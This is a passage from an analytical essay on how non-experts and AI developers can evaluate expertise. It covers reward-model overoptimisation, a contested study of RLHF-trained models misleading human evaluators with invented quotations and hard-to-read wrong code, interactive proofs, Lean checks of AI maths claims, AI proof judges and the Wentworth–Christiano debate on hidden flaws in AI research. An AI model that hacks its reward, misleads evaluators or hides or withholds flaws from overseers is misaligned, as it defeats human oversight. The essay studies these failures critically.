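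The difference Goldman cites between company-sponsored and nonprofit-sponsored cancer drug studies fits this, though it doesn't show that any company-sponsored study reached the wrong conclusion. Companies may, for example, mainly sponsor studies of drugs they already have reason to think work. Knowing who funded a source helps a novice judge the pressure on it, but the novice still has to guess how much that pressure affected its conclusions.

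A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to deal with, because there is no unbiased rival expert to compare against. Goldman describes how a research community might routinely exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders, or apply lax standards to its own results, because it competes with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. Colleagues from the same field would confirm the exaggeration despite their expertise, because they share the bias.

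Even sources with real expertise can recommend services that customers don't need. Economists call a service a credence good when customers can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. In more than a quarter of the visits the dentist recommended treatment anyway, and dentists with spare capacity did so more often. A filling feels much the same whether or not the tooth was decayed, so the patient can't tell from the result that the treatment was unnecessary.

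A patient who had correctly established that his dentist was an expert would have been no safer from unnecessary treatment. He needed a way to tell whether treatment was recommended because the tooth was bad or because the dentist had free appointments to fill. Dental training would give him that, and a second opinion from a dentist who will not be doing the work would largely do the same.

Evaluators can also damage expertise by asking experts to justify themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that often only other experts can follow an expert's reasons. Experts who must justify themselves to the public can make up reasons that outsiders will accept, or do only what they can justify to outsiders. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to point to a number on the chart. If her managers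 ask her to document a reason for every call to the doctor, she may call less often.

The nurse in this example has the skill and isn't faking anything, but stops using it because the evaluator looks for reasons he can follow as the sign of expertise, and those reasons leave out part of the skill. Nguyen does not think the public should stop asking experts for reasons, since these demands also expose corruption and prejudice. His argument partly supports the recognition version of the shared-capacity claim, because an evaluator who insists on recognising every good reason will get only the reasons he can recognise. This is an objection to making experts explain each decision, but a much weaker objection to checking how the nurse's patients fare.

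### Training against a model of approval

AI developers apply much more selection pressure than any jury could. To train a system on people's choices between pairs of answers, they often build a reward model that predicts those choices, then use its scores to improve the system. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the system writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, which again means choosing the best-looking candidate. Reinforcement learning instead changes the system itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

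Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 what happens when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then used a smaller model to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

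The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe its path with two formulas, in which d stands for how far the answers have moved from the system's original ones. (Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.)

gold score with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

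The coefficient α measures how much true improvement each step brings at first, and β measures how quickly further steps undo it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, when the developer picks from about 150 answers. Picking from more makes the chosen answer worse, and with about 24 million to pick from, it would be no better than one taken at random. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

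If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, a higher score would always mean a better answer on average, as in the first example with 1,000 candidates, and there would be no fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For instance, a reward model trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues did not expect the adversarial variant, because the models of the time (the GPT-3 series) were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

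Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold scores. But the developer still can't tell where true quality peaks, because the score he can see keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold model.

How much more data helps was unclear until recently. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an answer from a model very like the selection example, in which the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve and the evaluator learns about them only through comparisons. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence from the original system, the attainable improvement grows roughly as

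√(the smaller of log M and K)

Because of the logarithm, the improvement grows very slowly. When comparisons are the bottleneck, increasing them from a thousand to a million doubles log M but multiplies the improvement by only about 1.4. The formula also implies that developers should increase the amount of optimisation, K, in step with log M. If K is too small, some of what the reward model learned from the comparisons is wasted, and if it is too large, the developers risk overoptimisation.

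Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they took the best result that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. The square root of log M fitted these results closely, and far better than M or √M. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and marginally better for the smallest reward model when the comparisons were noisy, so the experiment is stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

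In both the theory and the experiment, the comparisons reflect true quality, sometimes with random errors. If evaluators instead consistently preferred the outward signs of expertise, more comparisons would make the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly.

### Misleading human evaluators

These experiments used a gold model in place of people, so they don't show whether training on approval makes a system better at fooling people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgments of similar answers or on general preferences from a public website. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest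 tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then paid people to judge whether the answers were right, with a bonus for correct judgments. The 35 people who judged answers to the passage questions had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes. Each evaluator saw a question only once and did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after training.

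| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more often correct than before. On one set of questions, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on those written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazy. But the trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and they argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained models had switched between the two. Their incorrect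 programs were harder to read and still passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct rather than for seeming correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison matters most for the argument from Goodhart's law because it suggests that the reward, rather than training itself, made the wrong answers more misleading.

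*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises serious doubt about how far these results apply to normal training. After reviewing the code and experiments, they concluded that much of the finding may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task). When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

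If they are right about the bugs, the figures in the table are little evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. The figures still show that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models heavily optimized for a poor reward, even though the evaluators were trying harder. But the models had seven billion parameters, the evaluators worked under time limits, and Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators of differing ability, so the experiment can't show how much protection greater expertise would have given them.

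### Distinctions an evaluator cannot draw

Wen's evaluators approved wrong programs because their tests gave the same result for those programs as for correct ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint by Mahran (2026), presents a general theory of this kind of failure. It divides everything an evaluator might encounter into groups whose members he can't tell apart, a division Mahran calls the evaluator's partition. The basic result is that the evaluator must give the same verdict on any two cases that appear the same to him, because his verdict depends only on how a case appears.

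An evaluator can therefore test only for distinctions he can see himself. Suppose he can tell red from green but not navy from black, and he asks people to sort coloured cards. With enough cards, he will catch anyone who confuses red with green, because they can't sort by a difference they don't see. A painter who distinguishes forty shades of blue will pass, but so will someone who sees no more than the evaluator does, and he won't be able to tell the two apart.

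Passing such a test therefore shows that the source draws the distinctions that the evaluator draws and has tested, but not whether it draws finer ones. The evaluator would not recognise the painter even with ten thousand more cards, but an evaluator with sharper eyes might. Mahran argues that, for the same reason, tests of behaviour alone can't establish that a source lacks an ability unless the evaluator can assume that the source is cooperating.

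The minimum also covers only the ability to tell things apart, which is less than competence. A person who can sort every shade of blue, for example, may be unable to paint. One of Mahran's tests requires a source to return something the evaluator can't distinguish from what he sent, and a system that merely copies its input passes.

This is compatible with the earlier arithmetic, in which a weak evaluator could identify the better of two sources, but the theory guarantees him nothing beyond the distinctions he can draw. He has to assume that a source that does well where he can see also does well where he can't. That assumption is the first to fail when sources are under pressure to satisfy him, because a source gains nothing by being right where he can't see it.

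### Does the evaluator need the expertise?

The argument set out at the beginning concludes that only an evaluator who perceives the expertise itself is safe. Taken literally, this rules out every evaluator. A doctor assessing a colleague also relies on outward signs, such as what the colleague says, his notes and the state of his patients, and a colleague who knows what other doctors look for can prepare for them. So if every imperfect sign fails under pressure, doctors can't judge doctors either, and the argument gives no reason to prefer judges who share the expertise. A doctor's advantage is that he can draw many fine distinctions, most of which are hard to fake.

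An outsider may need to draw only one of these distinctions, provided it is the one under attack. Wen's evaluators could have caught many of the wrong programs without becoming better programmers. Each programming problem came with a set of tests, 34 on average, that people had written without a time limit, and the study used these tests to decide which programs were correct. An evaluator who ran all of them could have identified wrong programs that passed his own few tests, even if he couldn't have written the full set or understood the program.

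Mahran's theory allows for this by letting a study count the evaluator's tools as part of the evaluator. A patient with access to a laboratory has a finer partition than the same patient without one. Several evaluators who pool what they see can also draw every distinction that any one of them can. Each new member helps only by separating cases that the others confuse, so a hospital administrator who notices that a surgeon's paperwork was altered may add more to a panel of five surgeons than a sixth surgeon would.

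The argument from Goodhart's law thus supports only the discrimination version of the shared-capacity claim. A sign that correlates with being right today will keep doing so when sources are under pressure to show it only if being right is easier than faking the sign, or if sources can't influence the sign at all.

It still takes expertise to notice how sources are faking a sign and to work out which distinction would expose them. For the programs, that took people who knew what kinds of input break a program. Others can use such a test without that knowledge until sources learn to pass it too. Then somebody who understands the field has to write another.

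## Checking the answer instead of the expert

Wen's evaluators passed many wrong programs because a handful of tests can't cover every input. Some answers, though, can be checked with a test that no wrong answer can pass. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in order will have to try 23 of them to find one that divides it, 83. But anyone can confirm the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. An evaluator who can multiply therefore doesn't need to know whether the two numbers came from a mathematician, a charlatan or a lucky guess.

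The gap between finding and checking widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that a computer can check the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, while finding them is practically impossible. Internet security depends on this gap, although nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard because decades of searching have turned up no fast method for ordinary computers.

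Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of questions that are easy to check in this way. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP because the number 83 proves that it does. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an everyday example, because filling in the grid takes a long time but checking a full grid is trivial. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions that no computer can answer quickly without help, though this too is unproved.

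Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short, checkable proofs only when the answer is "yes". If a sudoku grid has no solution, no filled-in grid can prove it, and there may be no other short proof. People who consult experts often hope for a "no", such as no tumour or no way for a thief to break into the software.

### Two balls and a coin

A man who can't tell red from green has a harder problem than someone checking a number's factors, because his friend can't write down anything that would show him the difference between a red ball and a green one. He can still test her by repeatedly choosing at random whether to swap the balls out of her sight, then asking her whether he did. If she were guessing, she would get 20 rounds in a row right only about once in a million attempts.

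This is the clearest counterexample to the strong forms of the shared-capacity claim. The man lacks the capacity he is testing for, both before and after the test. He does need a coin whose flips his friend can't see or predict. If he chooses for himself when to swap the balls, he will tend to alternate, as people usually do. A friend who learns to predict his choices 70% of the time will pass 20 rounds about once in 1,250 attempts, even if she can't tell the balls apart.

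The ball test is a simple interactive proof, an idea that computer scientists introduced in 1985. An evaluator with limited computing power and a supply of random numbers questions a source that may have unlimited computing power. (They call the evaluator the verifier and the source the prover.) The procedure must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest source can convince the evaluator with high probability.
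- Soundness: if the claim is false, no source can convince him except with low probability, whatever it does.

In the ball test, an honest friend always succeeds, while a bluffer fails each round half the time and is almost certain to fail at least once over many rounds. Soundness has to hold against every possible source, including the most skilful liar, so training a source to pass an interactive proof can't make false claims pass more often than the soundness limit allows. Interactive proofs are therefore safe from Goodhart's law, unlike credentials and fluent answers.

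In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the questions whose answers an evaluator can verify this way are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for the questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder questions. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A written proof might have to list a winning reply to every line of play, and for a large board it would be too long for anyone to read. But a poor Hex player with a computer could confirm the claim by asking a manageable number of random questions.

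When a yes-or-no problem is in PSPACE, the same problem with its answers swapped is too, so interaction can also prove that a sudoku grid has no solution. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any source has enough computing power to produce such a proof, and it rules out interactive proofs of this kind for problems outside PSPACE. Debate, in which two sources argue against each other before the evaluator, is an attempt to extend the idea.

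### Checking a sum without adding it up

Shamir's proof builds on a method called the sum-check, which is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that a source takes the formula

g(x, y) = x + 2xy

and claims that its values add up to 4 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true, and anyone could check it by adding them. With 30 variables, however, there would be over a billion values to add. The sum-check spares the evaluator that work. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

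1. The source sends a formula in x alone, which it says is g added up over y. An honest source sends 4x. The evaluator puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.
2. The evaluator picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it into the formula, which gives 20. The source now has to show that g(5, y) adds up to 20.
3. The source sends 5 + 10y. The evaluator puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20.
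4. The evaluator picks another random number, say 7, which gives 5 + 70 = 75. Then he works out g(5, 7) for himself. It is 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75, so he accepts the claim.

Now suppose the source claims a total of 6. It can't send 4x, which adds up to 4, so it might send 6x instead. But the lines 6x and 4x agree only at x = 0. At the evaluator's random 5, the false line gives 30 instead of 20, so the source has to defend another false claim. It might send 10 + 10y, which adds up to 30. At 7 this gives 80, but the evaluator has worked out 75 and rejects the claim.

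The liar escapes only if a random number falls where a false line crosses the true one. The chance of that is at most 1 in 101 in each round, or about 2% over both. With a prime near a billion instead of 101, the chance over both rounds would be about two in a billion. With 30 variables, none squared or raised to a higher power, the evaluator needs 30 short rounds and works out g once instead of a billion times.

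The evaluator needs very little knowledge for this, but he does need three things. The most demanding is a precise question. He has to calculate g himself in the last step, so he must have the formula, and a patient who wonders whether an operation is worth the risk has no such formula.

The evaluator also has to keep each random number secret until the source has committed itself to a formula. A source that knew he would pick 5 could falsely claim a total of 6 and send 46 + 15x. Modulo 101, the values of this formula at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 6, and its value at x = 5 is 20, so the source could answer honestly from then on and the evaluator would accept the lie. In the ball test, he likewise has to keep the coin flip hidden until his friend has answered.

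Lastly, he needs reliable arithmetic. If he gets g(5, 7) wrong, he may accept a liar or reject an honest source. He can use a computer, but then he has to trust the computer, which he shouldn't if the source controls it.

### Proof checkers and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can meet these conditions more often than most people because they can state many of their questions exactly. They commonly use a proof checker called Lean, a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests every step against fixed rules. The source writes out the whole proof in advance, so the evaluator needs no randomness and the program doesn't need to find the proof or explain why it works.

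In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by its Astra model, with formal proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs had a "sorry" count of zero. In Lean, "sorry" marks a step left unproved, so a count of zero rules out gaps of that kind. A careful reader would also check which axioms the proofs assume, because one can prove anything from a false axiom. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

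OpenAI's October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed result about the Riemann zeta function that is weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis but still remarkable.

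About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative says OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. The figures don't quite match, perhaps because OpenAI checked some results in other ways. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean versions could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

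Errors turned up within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, as Fakti explains, a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, which is to its credit, but if a one-day audit found errors, a longer one would probably find more.

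International Business Times reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the famous claims, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings. A computer had confirmed the formal statements of the results with Lean versions, but readers had to rely mainly on OpenAI's word for the others until experts could read them.

Some experts found OpenAI's manuscripts difficult to read. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) recounts an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague tried to read one on a problem he had long liked and said that as a journal referee he would have rejected it at once. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because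 a less capable judge tends to reject correct answers that it couldn't have found.

The advisory group had urged companies to disclose their models and prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name. Neither this missing information nor the number of problems the model failed to solve affects the correctness of a proof that Lean has checked, but both matter when nobody has checked the proof. A company that picks the most convincing results out of 4,000 attempts can end up with proofs that look right but are wrong.

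### What a proof checker can't confirm

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so someone who translated the theorem into Lean and forgot the word "positive" could refute it in one line with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept the refutation, which would be valid for the mistranslated statement but not for Fermat's theorem.

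A mathematician would spot that mistake immediately, but only someone who knows the field is likely to find one buried in a chain of specialised definitions. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, experts still had to validate the translation from the informal proof into code for the August results. Lean does reduce their work, because they need to read the statement and its definitions but not the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer.

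Checking a proof also doesn't show whether it is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. The problems were listed as "open" on Thomas Bloom's website only because he didn't know of a solution. A proof checker could have confirmed every solution without revealing that the announcement was wrong.

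### AI judges of proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs have no formal version, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Experts are scarce, so developers have begun using AI judges to check proofs too.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (August 2026) tested three cheap models as judges of 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad problems. Each judge saw a correct reference solution and passed or failed each proof. Their decisions matched those of human experts 80% to 87% of the time. Passing a proof only when all three judges passed it raised agreement to 88%. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

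The experts had passed 341 of the proofs. The unanimous rule passed about 265 of those and about 45 that the experts had failed, so roughly one in seven of its passes was wrong. A majority vote passed more of the sound proofs, but a quarter of its passes were wrong. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than GPT-OSS-120B, which cost about a hundredth as much. Grayzel suspects that the cheaper model kept up largely because it had a reference solution, since cheap judges trailed expensive ones by about ten percentage points in another study that provided none. That fits what Krumdick and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o an expert's answer.

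These figures would be much worse for open problems, where sound proofs are rarer. If only 5% of attempts succeeded and the unanimous rule kept the same error rates, it would pass about 39 sound proofs and 65 unsound ones out of 1,000 attempts. Even this estimate is optimistic, because an open problem has no reference solution.

In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges in this harder setting. They collected 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics for which they could find no published solution, preferring problems whose solutions would be fairly easy to check. Seven models attempted every problem, and four of them also judged every attempt. The table shows how many solutions each judge credited.

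| Judge | Solutions credited to GPT-6 Astra | To GPT-5.6 Sol | To the other five models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 9 | 5 | 22 |

All four judges ranked Astra first, and all four accepted the same eight of its solutions. They agreed less about the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the two OpenAI models more generously than any other judge did, and it was by far the strictest on the other models. It may favour models that resemble it, as judges did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues. Or it may be the best judge of the four, and the OpenAI models may be that much better. We can't tell from the table which is true, because nobody knows the correct verdicts. Li and colleagues warn that the judges may share errors, and that their agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong.

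A check can miss an error when it relies on the same mistake as the answer. In one attempt, Kimi K3 wrote a program for a counting problem on unusual surfaces and compared its results with a brute-force count. The two agreed because both used the same incorrect convention. An evaluator who saw only this agreement would have had good reason to trust the results, but an identity that did not depend on that convention exposed the mistake.

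### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Most research can't be checked the way a sum or a theorem can. AI developers would still like to delegate much of it to AI systems, including research on making those systems safe. In 2022 the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether people could judge the results. Christiano had written that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it.

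Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argued that people believe checking an answer is easier than finding one because they generalize from problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition. Those problems support the belief only for cases where checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

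Christiano replied that an evaluator doesn't have to deal with every possible case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to check it, but he can just ask for a taller pile. In the same way, he can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Another commenter added that the evaluator can demand evidence along with the answer. It is easy to multiply two large primes, but hard to recognise that the result is a product of two primes unless whoever made it also provides the primes.

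This seems to me a good answer to the halting example, but it has a drawback that Christiano's side tends to overlook. An evaluator who sends back whatever he can't check will also send back good work. If the best research is hard to check, he will have to settle for lesser work.

Wentworth's stronger argument is about deliberately hidden flaws. A source that wants to deceive the evaluator will look for work that seems fine to him, so he won't think to send it back. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

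Both are right, but about different kinds of work. Suppose that 20% of pieces of work are flawed, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the flawed ones and never rejects sound work. Then about 98% of what he accepts is sound, which is good enough for most purposes. But Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, describes a product built by 100 people that fails if any of them makes a mistake. If the reviewer accepts 100 pieces of work for such a product, the chance that all are sound is only about 8%.

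Christiano also pointed out that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. An attacker can hide one weakness anywhere in a large program, and a defender has to search the whole program for it, but once somebody points it out, others can usually see it. Evaluators could therefore use AI systems to search for flaws in other AI systems' work. A case from mathematics offers some support. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood pointed out a gap in 1890. They could then see that he was right. But the case also supports Wentworth, since experts had taken eleven years to find an honest mistake.

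Wentworth also argues that only a small fraction of the research proposals that look good are good, so a search for ones that look good will almost always end with a bad one. Christiano objects that this would be true of every imperfect evaluator, however able, which is hard to believe. He grants that a source can easily fool someone who evaluates its work briefly. But if the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics, he expects that doing good work soon becomes the easier way to pass. As with coaching and exams, the outcome depends on whether it is easier to fake the signs of good work or to earn them, and that probably varies by research field.

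In his 2024 post, Wentworth puts more weight on the evaluator's ignorance of what to look for. He thinks most things in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways buyers don't notice and manufacturers therefore have no reason to fix. If he outsourced part of an app, he could in principle ask for a formal proof that the code did what he wanted. But he expects that stating what he wanted precisely enough for a proof would take at least as much work as writing the code. And he has no idea how to state formally which fridge would be best for him.

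The fridge example is a real difficulty, but as a commenter pointed out, it has little to do with whether checking is easier than finding. Nobody has stated the problem precisely, so there is nothing exact to check. The buyer couldn't build a fridge, but he can easily confirm many things that matter to him, such as whether it keeps milk cold. Wentworth would reply that manufacturers will then attend to what buyers check and neglect the rest. That is a good reason not to infer the quality of the whole from the parts one can test, and a source under training would have the same incentive. Judging work that has no formal test of quality requires other methods.

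I think Wentworth is right that checking isn't easier in general, but as Christiano argues, evaluators can often make it easier. Lean does this for mathematical proofs, and it took mathematicians and programmers years to build. Christiano's proposal to use AI systems as critics is less secure. When a critic reports a flaw, an evaluator can usually confirm it, but when it reports none, the evaluator has nothing to confirm. The evaluator could plant flaws to measure how often the critic misses them, but this would reveal little about whether it catches flaws that a source hid on purpose, or whether it deliberately withholds flaws it finds.

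## Track records and tests of forecasters

Goldman argues that novices can verify experts by their track records, using cases such as a predicted eclipse that anyone in Santa Fe on the right day in 2130 will be able to check by looking up. The novice still has to rule out luck. A doctor who keeps choosing the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to be guessing, but correct yes-or-no forecasts are weaker evidence of skill. If 1,000 pundits guess at random the winners of ten two-way elections, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. A novice who hears only about that pundit will be badly misled, so he should ask how many others were guessing.

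Few people have time to test many experts, but Goldman thinks verifying a few can help a novice identify others. The verified experts can appraise people the novice has never tested, and those they trained probably have similar knowledge.

### What working brakes show

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads are worn out and replaces them, and the brakes then work well. Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that this result is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. The driver never finds out what would have happened if she had kept them. She could ask how often her friends' mechanics replace pads, but her friends may drive on flatter roads or brake less sharply. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning many drivers to mechanics.

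A track record can show that patients recovered after a treatment, but not that they would have stayed ill without it, unless similar patients went untreated. The Swiss patients whose dentists recommended needless treatment faced this problem. Much of the advice people want from experts is about what difference an action would make.

Sometimes experts disagree about what counts as success. Levy's example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the disease but did economic and psychological harm that is very hard to measure. He adds that when a record is easy to read, people usually read it and the dispute ends. If so, the disputes that last are mostly ones that track records can't settle, and track records settle disputes more often than a list of current controversies would suggest. Levy's doubts about track records extend to the other signs on Goldman's list.

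### When everyone follows the early winners

Complete and accurate records can still mislead people who use them too soon. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possible rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her beliefs, though some scientists do this more accurately than others. She then moves part of the way towards the average opinion of the colleagues whose predictions have been best so far. All the scientists can see one another's full records. In the comparison version, they rate one another in the same way but form their beliefs only from their own tosses.

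In 600 runs of 100 steps each, the scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate on average than those who listened to nobody. The most influential scientists were also much less likely to be the most accurate. Huang explains that a few scientists do well early on by luck, and the others then adopt their opinions. Once everyone believes nearly the same thing, it is hard to tell them apart even with a long record. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, the usual statistical standards require about 16,500 tosses to distinguish a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 72%.

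Listening to others made the scientists much more accurate when they waited until the 51st toss to start. Accuracy improved less when half of them chose whom to listen to at random, because they sometimes listened to poor forecasters. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, since data are often expensive and individual scientists have no reason to listen to colleagues with bad records.

These scientists all toss the coin, so none of them is a complete novice. An outsider who reads their records without influencing anyone doesn't cause the problem Huang describes, but it still affects him if he takes a shortcut and trusts whichever scientist the others respect most.

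### How to pass a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry, so an evaluator has to judge many of her forecasts together. They are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, on about 20% of the days when she says 20%, and so on. (This is different from calibrating a source, which means comparing its answers with one's own opinions.)

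The table shows alternating rainy and dry days. It combines examples from Foster and Hart (2023) and from Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011).

| Forecaster | Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often it rained when the forecaster gave that forecast. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened that day, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecaster C is slightly miscalibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful.

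Checking calibration can still expose bad forecasters. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came about 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came about 12% of the time.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test by randomising his forecasts, as Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). If he follows a fixed rule instead, an opponent who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, keep the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and make it rain whenever the chance is lower. His forecasts will then stay badly calibrated forever. Randomising prevents this because the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the exact forecast.

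Foster later published a simpler method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, which randomises only between two nearly equal forecasts. A method of this kind can work as follows:

1. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a separate record for each.
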